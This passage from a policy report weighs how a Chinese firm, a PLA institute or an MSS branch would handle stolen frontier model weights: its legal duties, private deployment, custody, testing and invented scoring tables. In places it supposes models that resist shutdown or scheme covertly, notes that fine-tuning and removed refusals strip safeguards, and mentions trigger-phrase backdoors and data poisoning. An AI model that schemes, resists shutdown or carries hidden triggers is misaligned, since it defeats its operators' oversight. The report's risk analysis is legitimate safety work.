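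The same habit would be dangerous with model weights, because every extra copy could leak. If each office with a copy had an independent 2% chance of losing control of it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 43 offices would be about 58%. Headquarters could avoid the added risk by keeping the weights on one system and giving the bureaus only a connection to it. It would also have only one set of logs to check.

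Contractors would make custody of a stolen model even harder. A firm that already sells stolen data to several state customers might also sell copies of the model, as might its employees. Contractors are useful partly because the ministry can disown them, so officers may prefer not to have detailed records of their work, but monitoring a model for loss of control requires such records. Hackers do sometimes keep them. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude automatically documented each stage, which made it easy for one operator to take over from another.

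Secrecy also weakens testing, because fewer people can look for faults. If a model at one bureau did not stop when ordered to, officers there might tell their superiors but have no way of warning another bureau using the same model. Or they might keep quiet, because the ministry has been through several years of purges and loyalty campaigns.

The MSS may already have access to expert testers. Hou Yuanwei, a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group, comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers have long described as an arm of the MSS. Another vice-chair comes from an MPS research institute. The group's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and model guardrails. If the foreign researchers are right, the MSS helps write China's civilian AI safety standards and could ask people it trusts to apply them to a stolen model.

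None of the leaks, charges, notices and studies described above contains a Ministry of State Security standard for testing AI, the result of a safety test or a rule for officers who use a model.

### The habit of keeping secrets

The best reason to expect care from the MSS is that it guards valuable secrets every day. Intelligence services practise "compartmenting", in which each officer learns only what the job requires. If the ministry handled a stolen model this way, it would let few people use it, keep it on a network with no internet connection and strictly limit who could copy the weights. These measures would make it much harder for criminals to get the model, and harder for the model to spread by itself. Lin's account of the ministry's long, covert operations abroad suggests that at least some of its people have the discipline this requires.

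The MSS has a weaker record at home. Shortly before Xi took power, Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a large network of American informants, some of them inside the ministry. In 2012 an aide to one of its deputy ministers was suspected of passing information to the CIA. Xi's purges were partly a response to such failures, and the ministry may be more secure now. A CIA informant who copied a stolen American model would do little harm, since the United States already has it. An employee who sold the weights to a criminal gang would be a much bigger problem, and compartmenting reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

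Compartmenting also conflicts with the reasons for wanting such a model. The officers in the memos hoped to combine data from cameras, number plates, phones and contacts in one program to find connections between them. Limiting a model to one of these sources would be safer but would prevent it from finding those connections. A model with access to everything would be a very powerful tool for catching spies, but it would also have access to far more of the ministry's secrets than almost any single officer, and the ministry would have to trust it not to misuse them.

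## Ties between the firms and the military and security services

If the PLA or the MSS could take a stolen model from Alibaba, it would matter less which of the three received it first. A model can pass from a firm to the state in three main ways. An intelligence agency can demand it, a military customer can buy it, or anyone can download it if the firm publishes the weights.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

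China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help. The Chinese verb it uses, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "demand". Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

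MSS officers could use these articles to ask Zhipu for a copy of an unreleased model. As with a theft, the copy would not include the filters that run on Zhipu's servers, and the law does not require the officers to replace them. The officers could instead ask for an account on Zhipu's own service, where the filters would work as usual unless the officers asked Zhipu to turn them off.

Analysts disagree about how far the law reaches. The think-tank report *Red Lines* concedes that "practical friction" slows the military's use of civilian technology, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, takes the same view of Alibaba, which he says "has no choice" about giving up customers' data (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

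The narrower reading relies on the words "in accordance with the law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to protect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations. In 2018 lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued on behalf of Huawei that the state could not force the company to plant backdoors in its equipment under Chinese law. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that statutory limits mean little if a company can't get a court to enforce them against the state.

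Clarke has the better argument, but it also makes the 2017 law less important. If no court will restrain the MSS, the ministry could put pressure on a firm without citing any article. Moolenaar's own example is Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who criticized financial regulators in 2020. The authorities then halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, without needing an intelligence law.

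A firm would therefore almost certainly hand over a particular model if a senior official insisted, though it might delay, bargain or offer an older version. There is no public case of an agency using the law to obtain a model's weights, but Article 7 would forbid the firm to disclose such a case. It also makes a firm's denial that it has helped the intelligence services weak evidence.

The law also covers only the intelligence agencies, which Article 5 defines as the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. A naval hospital that wants a model for medical records therefore can't invoke the law and has to buy or download one.

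*Red Lines* also goes too far in claiming that China's AI rules give the authorities access to models' parameters, or weights. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give inspectors necessary technical and data support. An official might stretch "support" to include the weights, but the article doesn't mention them.

### Contracts and free downloads

Military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian technology for military needs and military technology for civilian ones, became a national priority in 2017. For language models, it mostly means ordinary purchasing. The winning bidder is often an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' hardware and software into a working system. The integrator can install a model without the developer's involvement in the project.

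McFaul and Bresnick describe a May 2025 request by a PLA laboratory to buy sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The laboratory planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion. Models of this kind were free to download, so Alibaba need not have known about the project.

Evidence of ties often leaves the firm's own role unclear. A tender that names Qwen shows that a military buyer wants Qwen, but Alibaba might have sold the system, helped the integrator or done nothing at all. Alibaba says it holds no military licence, but that doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, because the integrator can hold whatever clearance the project requires.

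Chinese researchers wrote in June 2024 that they had used Meta's Llama models for "intelligence policing", processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions, according to Taipei Times (2024). PLA researchers had also adapted Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. This doesn't show that Meta works for the PLA. Similar evidence about a Chinese firm is slightly more suggestive, because the army could pressure the firm to cooperate, but it doesn't establish cooperation.

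### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine affiliated companies on its Entity List on 16 January 2025. American companies need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. The department gave its reasons in one sentence of the published rule (Federal Register, 2025), stating that the companies advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

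That sentence doesn't identify a contract, a military unit or a product. The legal standard for listing a company is "reasonable cause to believe," based on specific facts that officials don't have to publish. The committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a company staying on the list doesn't show that the evidence against it is sound.

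Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025). Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* reported that the company also said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business. Digital Policy Alert lists the rule as still in force.

Somewhat firmer evidence comes from the 2024 notice requesting GLM on a military office network, and from DataExa's statement that it used ChatGLM for Tianji. Zhipu had published weights for some of these models, so neither case proves that it dealt directly with the military customer.

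Some observers think outsiders exaggerate Zhipu's military ties, since much of its state money comes from cities and the PLA seems to trust it little. Cities do provide much of the state money. Besides Beijing's state-owned capital, investment arms of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in March 2025. A city usually wants jobs, tax revenue and a local technology industry. Private companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, have also invested, according to BusinessWorld.

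The claim about trust is weaker. Military buyers name DeepSeek far more often than Zhipu, but DeepSeek's models were famous and free to download, so the difference may have little to do with trust. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, which suggests that a firm's ownership doesn't reliably predict whether the PLA will use its models. Zhipu's municipal backing makes military control of the company less likely, but it doesn't prevent the military from running GLM on its own networks.

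### Alibaba's two disputes with Washington

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. The memo also alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA customers' data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records. The Financial Times could not verify the claims, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. Alibaba called them "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" trying to undermine a trade deal.

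According to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US*, the memo included declassified intelligence, but the newspaper's report did not specify which capabilities Alibaba had supplied or for which operations. If the claim about payment records is true, it shows that Alibaba gives the state things it holds, which would be relevant if it held a stolen model. It would be much weaker evidence that Alibaba's AI engineers work with the army.

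China's embassy in Washington replied that the government would never require companies to collect or provide data located abroad in violation of local laws. Even if kept, that promise wouldn't cover a model that Alibaba stored on servers in China.

The second dispute concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. The Pentagon told Congress in a letter dated 7 October 2025 that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the list, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). Washington and Beijing agreed a trade truce about three weeks later. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon published a list with both names in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. The Pentagon added both firms on 8 June, among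 65 new entries, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Its view of them had apparently changed little in eight months, so diplomacy probably influenced the timing. Another firm's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has no military ties.

The Pentagon listed Alibaba after determining that it was "indirectly affiliated with" the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It concluded that these ties made Alibaba a military-civil fusion contributor to the defence industry, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Neither is a direct tie to the PLA. The Pentagon did allege an indirect affiliation with the PLA when it listed WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company.

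Alibaba sued the US Defense Department on 23 June. It says that it has an independent board and no relationship with the state-assets commission. It also says that every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the industry ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate," as quoted in ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used all over the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The engineer was following the international custom in software security, so Alibaba evidently wasn't acting as an arm of the state by default. But the industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well, and other engineers will have learned to report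 flaws to the ministry promptly.

On 26 October 2026 a federal judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction that lets it keep lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors. Alibaba remains on the Pentagon's list, and its main challenge to the listing continues, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). In other cases, an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record didn't support one of the Pentagon's conclusions, and told a lower court to reconsider. WuXi AppTec won an order blocking its listing for now. These rulings are a reason not to treat a listing as proof of military ties.

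### Baidu and an exercise about Libya

The best-known allegation against Baidu concerns an experiment with its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University described the experiment in a military journal in December 2023. According to Newsday, they asked Ernie Bot to generate response plans for Libyan troops facing an American attack. They also gave iFlytek's Spark model a map made by a military AI system, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*.

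That newspaper article at first described a "physical link" between Ernie Bot and the PLA unit. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day, 15 January 2024, losing the company about HK$36 billion in value, according to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*. The newspaper later changed the wording to say that the laboratory had tested its system on Baidu's model.

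Baidu's *Response to Media Reports* (2024) told investors that the researchers had used functions available to any user, and that the company had no business collaboration with them or their institutions and had provided no tailored service. This is specific and believable, since anyone with an account could have done the experiment. But the statement calls the researchers "scholars at a Chinese university" without mentioning that the university belongs to the PLA. It also doesn't rule out work for other military bodies, or work that began later.

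Soldiers can also use a firm's AI through its public chatbot, and this fourth route is the only one that leaves all the firm's safeguards in place. Baidu could filter the researchers' questions, log them and close the account. But few officers would type real war plans into a service that Baidu's staff can read.

Baidu also rejected its place on the Pentagon's list, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Baptista and Chen don't name Baidu among the companies challenging their listings in court. The listing has few immediate legal effects (Fortune, 2026), although it restricts business with the American military.

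### What happens in a private deployment

Zhipu reported in its prospectus that roughly 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from private deployment, in which its models are installed on the customer's own hardware. Many of the customers are ordinary companies, so this doesn't make Zhipu a military supplier, but it does mean the firm is used to handing over models for customers to run themselves.

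Suppose a PLA headquarters wants to use Zhipu's GLM model to search its documents. Engineers from Zhipu or an integrator copy the weights and the software that runs them onto servers in the headquarters. If the weights are secret, Zhipu may encrypt them or forbid copying in the contract. But the headquarters still has the servers, and it doesn't have to let Zhipu's staff back in to check.

The supplier can install a guard model such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to filter content and can recommend settings, but the headquarters' administrators decide what to block and who gets an account. They might block questions about the commander's movements and allow questions about explosives.

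The headquarters may then fine-tune the model on its own documents to teach it military vocabulary. This can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Researchers at Princeton and other institutions showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples could make it more willing to answer harmful requests. A careful customer would repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer's results no longer apply to the modified model.

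When officers use the model, the headquarters' servers log their questions and its answers. Zhipu sees none of these logs unless the headquarters sends it a sample, so if an officer spends a week asking about nerve agents, only the headquarters can notice.

The last difficulty is updating the models. A firm can replace a faulty model on its own service overnight, but on an isolated military network someone has to bring in the new version, check it for malicious code and persuade the unit to accept a change to a system that seems to work. If Zhipu discovered in June that a model sometimes resisted shutdown, a military headquarters might still be running the old version in December.

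The table compares what happens to a developer's safety measures in each case.

| Safety measure | Firm's own service | Private deployment | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills removed in training | Kept | Kept unless the customer retrains the model | Kept unless the user retrains the model |
| Trained refusals | Kept | Kept at first, but the customer can remove them | Kept at first, but the user can remove them |
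| Filters | The firm sets them | The customer sets them, perhaps with the supplier's help | None unless the user adds them |
| Account checks and logs | The firm controls them | The customer controls them | None unless the user adds them |
| Corrections | The firm installs them | The supplier offers them and the customer decides | The user must find and install them |
| Power to suspend a user | The firm has it | The customer has it | Only whoever runs the model has it |

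Under a contract, the unit using the model can ask the developer for help. Zhipu's engineers could explain known weaknesses, share test results and train the unit's staff, though they would have a commercial reason not to dwell on the weaknesses. If an integrator has instead downloaded the model for free, the unit may never speak to anyone who built it.

Private deployment is probably the norm in the PLA. Most of the requests for AI chips that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for use on the buyer's premises, though several sought cloud computing. One PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supplier's supercomputer. The supplier might then see how much computing the unit uses, but not necessarily what it asks a model.

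The state can obtain a firm's model without the people and servers that made it safer. To retain them, it would have to let the firm keep running the model, which would let the firm's staff see how soldiers or spies used it. An intelligence service would find that hard to accept, although it could give security clearance to a small team from the firm.

### What a firm would risk by accepting a stolen model

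Firms and state bodies also remain separate because they have different things to lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Baidu's on Nasdaq, and both firms have foreign investors and partners. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% after a newspaper report about what may have been an ordinary user account. Proof that it was running a stolen American model would do far more damage. If the MSS offered Baidu such a model, its managers would have good reason not to want it, even if they couldn't safely refuse.

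The threat of being blacklisted by Washington no longer deters Zhipu much, because American officials already refuse licences for sales to it by default. It still has to worry about overseas customers and shareholders in Hong Kong. If the ministry wanted a willing company with the skill to run a frontier model, Zhipu would be a more natural choice than Alibaba or Baidu.

The ministry would also have no reason to give up its own copy. If Zhipu ended up running the stolen model, at least two organizations would probably have it, and Zhipu's safeguards would protect only the copy on Zhipu's servers.

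## How care would differ if each body received the same stolen model

Suppose that Chinese hackers copied the weights of an American model that was excellent at hacking and could help make a biological weapon. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Any account of how a recipient would treat such a model is therefore a projection from how that recipient treats other models.

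### Who would probably run it

The motive for the theft is the best clue to who would receive the model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that China has two main reasons to steal AI: the leading models now give an advantage in hacking, and stolen technology can strengthen Chinese industry at the expense of American companies. A model stolen for hacking would probably go to the MSS, the PLA's Cyberspace Force or their contractors, while one stolen to strengthen industry would probably go to a firm.

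Lohn also pointed out that China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. Anyone who stole it for that reason would test at least its hacking ability.

In the best-known scenario, a firm is in charge of the stolen model. In *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), Party leaders order spies and hackers to steal a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company. A research collective led by the fictional Chinese firm DeepCent uses it to speed up its own AI research. The collective works at a secured site beside a nuclear power plant, with no outside network connections. In a second story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the Party also orders the theft, when DeepCent is more than six months behind.

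These stories suggest a mixed arrangement in which a firm's engineers run the model under state guard, though the stories are not evidence of Chinese plans. Such an arrangement would combine the firm's expertise with the state's secrecy.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing would do with a Chinese-made model as good at hacking as Mythos. On average, four contributors gave a 32.5% chance to an open release with little interference, 45% to a rollout that starts with ministries and trusted companies, and 22.5% to a model that the laboratories and the state keep secret. Their estimates for the last outcome ranged from 10% to 45%. An open release would be less likely for a stolen model, because it could expose the theft.

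The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites the Chinese military's use of American open models as a reason to expect it to use stolen ones. This is only modest evidence, because any PLA unit can download an open model, whereas someone senior would probably decide who got a stolen one.

### A firm builds it into a public product

A firm that put the stolen model into a chatbot would first have to register and test it. It would have to submit another model's training-data records or invent them, so its registration file would be false.

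The firm would still need to test the model's answers, and those tests could be genuine. An American model will readily discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid, so the firm would have to retrain it before it could pass. A careful firm would then repeat its tests on hacking and weapons, even though registration wouldn't require them.

The firm would keep the weights on its own servers to hide their origin. It could add filters, suspend users and read the logs for signs that the model was escaping control. Foreign testers could also buy access and examine the product, believing the firm had developed the model itself.

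Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, argues that a thief would avoid selling public access to a stolen model, partly because the original developer has more chips and lower costs, so the thief would make little money. Banerjee's example is Russia, and the argument is weaker for China. Lohn notes that American developers block their services in China, as does China's own firewall. A Chinese firm selling at home would therefore hardly compete with the original developer.

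The better reason is that the theft could be exposed. A developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a product it suspected of using the stolen model. The thief can't easily train away a response to a phrase it doesn't know. Some Chinese researchers have worked on hiding where a model came from, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, but their work concerns models trained on another model's answers, not copied weights. A firm that used the stolen model publicly would risk exposure for as long as the product was on sale.

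### The same firm uses it only in-house

A firm that gave the model only to its own engineers would not have to register it. China's 2026 rules on ethics committees might still apply, but the firm could hardly describe the project honestly to a committee without admitting the theft.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They may also let an in-house model edit experimental code or start training runs, which they would never allow a customer's chatbot to do. The paper covers American and European law, but Chinese engineers have the same reasons to want a model with fewer restrictions. California requires large developers to summarize their internal use every quarter, but China has no published equivalent.

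The firm's own staff would do any testing, and they would probably be the same people waiting to use the model. Some of the usual safeguards, such as filtering questions about nerve agents, would matter less in-house than on a public chatbot because the users would be known employees.

Loss of control would be a greater concern. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research. Such a model could influence the design of its successors. The danger would be harder to manage with a stolen model because the firm could not consult the people who trained it. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies give in-house models minimal scrutiny but acknowledge there is no public evidence either way.

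The firm would have good reason to let only a few people copy the weights, because a leak would reveal the theft. But it would get the most value from the model if many engineers could use it.

### A PLA institute runs it on a closed network

If an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences installed the model on a network with no internet connection and used it to analyse foreign weapons, no published AI rule would require the institute to test the model.

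The institute would probably test the model only on that task. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in China. Civilian institutes know how to evaluate models, but they don't seem to have the links with security bodies needed to test one under classified conditions. The army's Science and Technology Commission has its own channel for finding useful commercial technology, but finding a model's dangers takes a different skill.

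Good testing is possible in secret. The US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to the Asia Society. An institute could run similar tests by recruiting civilian experts and giving them clearance. There is no public sign that the PLA has done this for a frontier model.

The institute would probably remove any refusals that got in the way. Its own administrators would have to watch for loss of control, though the closed network would help contain the model and protect the weights.

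### An MSS branch runs it through a contractor

If a provincial branch of the MSS wanted the model for hacking, a completely closed network would be of little use, because the model would have to reach foreign computers. That access would make loss of control more dangerous.

The National Intelligence Law would require the contractor to cooperate and keep quiet, but not to test the model. The contractor would have a commercial reason to check whether its attacks worked. It would also want to remove any refusals to help with hacking, and it might remove all other refusals too, since that could be simpler than choosing among them. If the model did something unexpected on a foreign network, the contractor might notice before anyone else but be the least likely to report it.

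Much would depend on whether the ministry gave the contractor the model file or only a connection to the ministry's servers. With the file, a small contractor would probably have to rent powerful chips from a cloud company, whose staff might have access to the machines.

Contractors may also serve several state bodies at once. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, reports that a company in Guangdong appears to have built a network for hiding the origin of cyberattacks. Almost a dozen Chinese hacking groups used it. The company's alleged customers are the PLA and the police ministry, so the case isn't evidence about the MSS, but it shows how a mistake at one supplier could affect several agencies that would never have shared a secret directly.

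### The four cases side by side

In the table, "documented" means a published law or record supports the entry for that kind of body, though never for a stolen model. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the body's incentives or its handling of other models. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't favour any answer.

| | Firm, public product | Same firm, in-house | PLA institute, closed network | MSS branch, contractor |
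|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published legal duty to test | Registration tests before launch (documented) | None under the registration rules (documented) | No binding AI rule (documented) | No binding AI rule (documented) |
| Who tests | The firm, and outsiders who use the product (documented) | The firm's own staff (inferred) | The institute, mainly on the assigned task (inferred) | Unknown |
| Safeguards that remain | Refusals on the topics that registration covers (documented) | Some refusals and few filters (inferred) | Refusals that don't obstruct the work (inferred) | Few or none on hacking (inferred) |
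| Who watches for loss of control | The firm, through its logs (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| How the weights are kept | On the firm's servers (inferred) | On the firm's servers, with access for few people (inferred) | On an isolated network (inferred) | Unknown |

Only six of the 20 entries are documented, and four of those describe the law rather than anyone's conduct. Three of the five unknowns concern loss of control, the risk that is hardest to correct afterwards, so a ranking of the four cases would be least reliable on that risk.

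None of the scenario writers and security researchers mentioned so far compares how carefully a Chinese firm, the PLA and the MSS would handle the same stolen weights. The three answers below are arguments constructed for this report, although some of their premises have real defenders.

### First answer: the recipient matters much

A firm employs professional model testers and has a regulator, customers who can leave and a product that outsiders can examine. A PLA institute has fewer of these, and an MSS branch has almost none. On this view, a firm would take much more care with the stolen model than either of them would.

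The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that legal, commercial and reputational constraints encourage legitimate developers to deploy models safely, and that people who steal weights would not face those constraints. But it contrasts legitimate companies with malicious actors, and a Chinese firm with a stolen model would be partly both, because it would be hiding a crime while still having a reputation to protect.

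Outside pressure is only part of the argument, because habits can outlast the pressures that created them. A company engineer who runs the same attacks on every new model will probably run them on a stolen one too, since the scripts already exist and take little effort to use. A military institute might have to write the scripts first.

One reply is that a public product also needs far more protection. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million wants to build a weapon. A chatbot with 50 million users would have 50 such people, and if its safeguards stopped nine out of ten, five would still get help. Even if the rate among intelligence analysts were one in 1,000, a unit with 50 analysts and no safeguards would have an expected 0.05 such people. The firm would therefore take more care against misuse by individuals but still cause more of it.

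The more damaging reply is that most of the firm's advantages depend on using the model openly, which a firm would probably avoid if Banerjee is right about the risk of exposure.

### Second answer: it matters little, because theft forces secrecy

Secrecy would remove most of the outside pressure on a firm. Customers couldn't complain about a model they had never seen, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would have no file to inspect. The firm would have reason to avoid outside testers, who would ask where the model came from. Most of its safety staff might not know about the model, and those who did couldn't ask colleagues elsewhere for advice. If an intelligence agency had supplied the model, an engineer who spoke out would also break the secrecy duty in the National Intelligence Law.

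Logs that showed the model resisting its operators would also prove that the firm had the stolen model. A manager who feared discovery might therefore keep fewer records, which would make loss of control harder to detect.

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a similar case about American companies. It predicts that a secret project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether its most advanced systems were trustworthy, and an equally small group of leaders to decide which warnings to take seriously. It estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The estimate is a guess, but a small team under pressure to produce results would have few people to tell it that it was wrong, whether it worked in Hangzhou or at a military academy.

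However, secrecy reduces the pressure on a firm to take precautions more than its ability to take them. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test in-house models for scheming, restrict who can use them, set up an oversight board and share safety information with cleared staff and government agencies. A firm could do nearly all of this without telling the public. If the stolen model was already on sale in the United States, the firm could also learn about many of its dangers from the developer's system card, without having to test for them itself. It would not have that help with a model stolen before release.

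Secrecy might also change which dangers get attention. When the American company in *AI 2027* decides to keep a model in-house, its safety team worries less about customers misusing it and more about whether it has developed the wrong goals. A Chinese firm could sensibly make the same adjustment, but it would not be required to.

The argument does show that secrecy would remove more outside pressure to be careful from a firm than from the MSS, which already works without customers, published tests or outside reviewers. We should expect the gap in care between them to narrow mainly because the firm becomes less careful. But the firm would still have its trained staff, so the gap need not disappear.

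### Third answer: state bodies might be more careful in some respects

The PLA and the MSS have no business reason to publish weights, and both belong to a system that values top-down control. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they could threaten the Party's power. Uren expects Chinese regulators to restrict the release of very capable models because some of the hacks carried out with them would embarrass the Party. The argument that the army or the ministry would be more careful than a firm is constructed for this report, and neither writer makes it.

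Custody is the best part of this care. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtained the weights next could distribute an unrestricted version widely. A body that kept the file on one isolated network would make that less likely.

State bodies might also examine the model more suspiciously than the firms would. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders are well aware that a developer can build its own views or hidden triggers into a model. American research has shown that 250 documents can be enough to plant a trigger, and code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. An intelligence officer who knew this would have good reason not to use stolen weights until someone had checked them for traps.

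Fear of blame could cause further delay. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, officials ordered to evaluate a model before deploying it keep evaluating because nobody wants to be responsible for what happens after its release. But in the same scenario the MSS gets early access and uses the model to search for flaws it can exploit abroad, so the delay protects China more than anyone else.

The state's advantage in custody is smaller than it looks, because a firm hiding a theft would not publish the weights either. The advantage would mostly come from stronger physical security and from not releasing later models trained with the stolen one's help, as a firm might.

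Wanting control also doesn't give an army the skill to test for it. Much of the visible Chinese expertise is civilian. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and measurable. A PLA institute that brought in such people might do better than a firm in a hurry, but one that relied on obedience drills might wrongly believe it was in control.

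### An invented calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first two answers can both be reasonable. On a scale of care from 0 to 1, a firm scores 0.5 if it uses the stolen model publicly and 0.25 if it uses it secretly. A state body scores 0.2. The firm therefore scores 0.3 higher than the state body in public use and 0.05 higher in secret use.

If the firm has a 90% chance of using the model publicly, its expected advantage is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275. If the chance is 10%, the expected advantage is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. The table also shows the results for a slightly more careful state body.

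| Chance of public use | Firm's advantage if the state body scores 0.2 | Firm's advantage if the state body scores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 10% | 0.075 | -0.025 |

The minus sign means the state body would be more careful on average. If the state body's score is 0.3, the two would be equally careful on average when the chance of public use is 20%.

The chance of public use matters a lot. Lowering it from 90% to 10% lowers the firm's score by 0.2, twice the effect of raising the state body's care from 0.2 to 0.3. Someone who thinks a stolen model would end up in a commercial chatbot should care a great deal who receives it, because at a 90% chance of public use the state body would have to score above 0.475 to overtake the firm. Someone who expects secret use should be unsure even which recipient is safer, because a small error in an unmeasured score can reverse the answer.

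The chance of public use also depends less on the firm than on whether it has to hide the model. The same managers and engineers would take half as much care if they had to hide it. If public use is rare because the original developer can recognize its model, the 10% row is more realistic.

### What a single score hides

The scores of 0.25 and 0.2 for secret use are close, but could belong to very different operators. Suppose they are averages of these four scores, which are also invented.

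| Kind of care | Firm, secret use | State body |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Misuse safeguards | 0.2 | 0 |
| Watching for loss of control | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Custody of the weights | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.2** |

Even if two people agree on every number in the table, the one who mainly fears that criminals will get the model should prefer the state body, and the one who mainly fears an undiscovered flaw should prefer the firm. For example, if custody counts for half of the total and the other three factors share the rest equally, the state body scores 0.30 and the firm about 0.23.

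Averaging also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which is often a mistake. A well-guarded model can still damage the network it runs on if nobody has tested it, and testing does little to limit the harm once an employee has sold the weights. With stolen weights, the weakest kind of care may matter more than the average.

These scores also do not measure the harm that an operator intends. In ChinaTalk's third scenario, the security services keep the strongest version of a Chinese model for themselves and guard it well. The model does what they want throughout, as they use it to break into Paraguay's citizen records and frighten the government into dropping its recognition of Taiwan.
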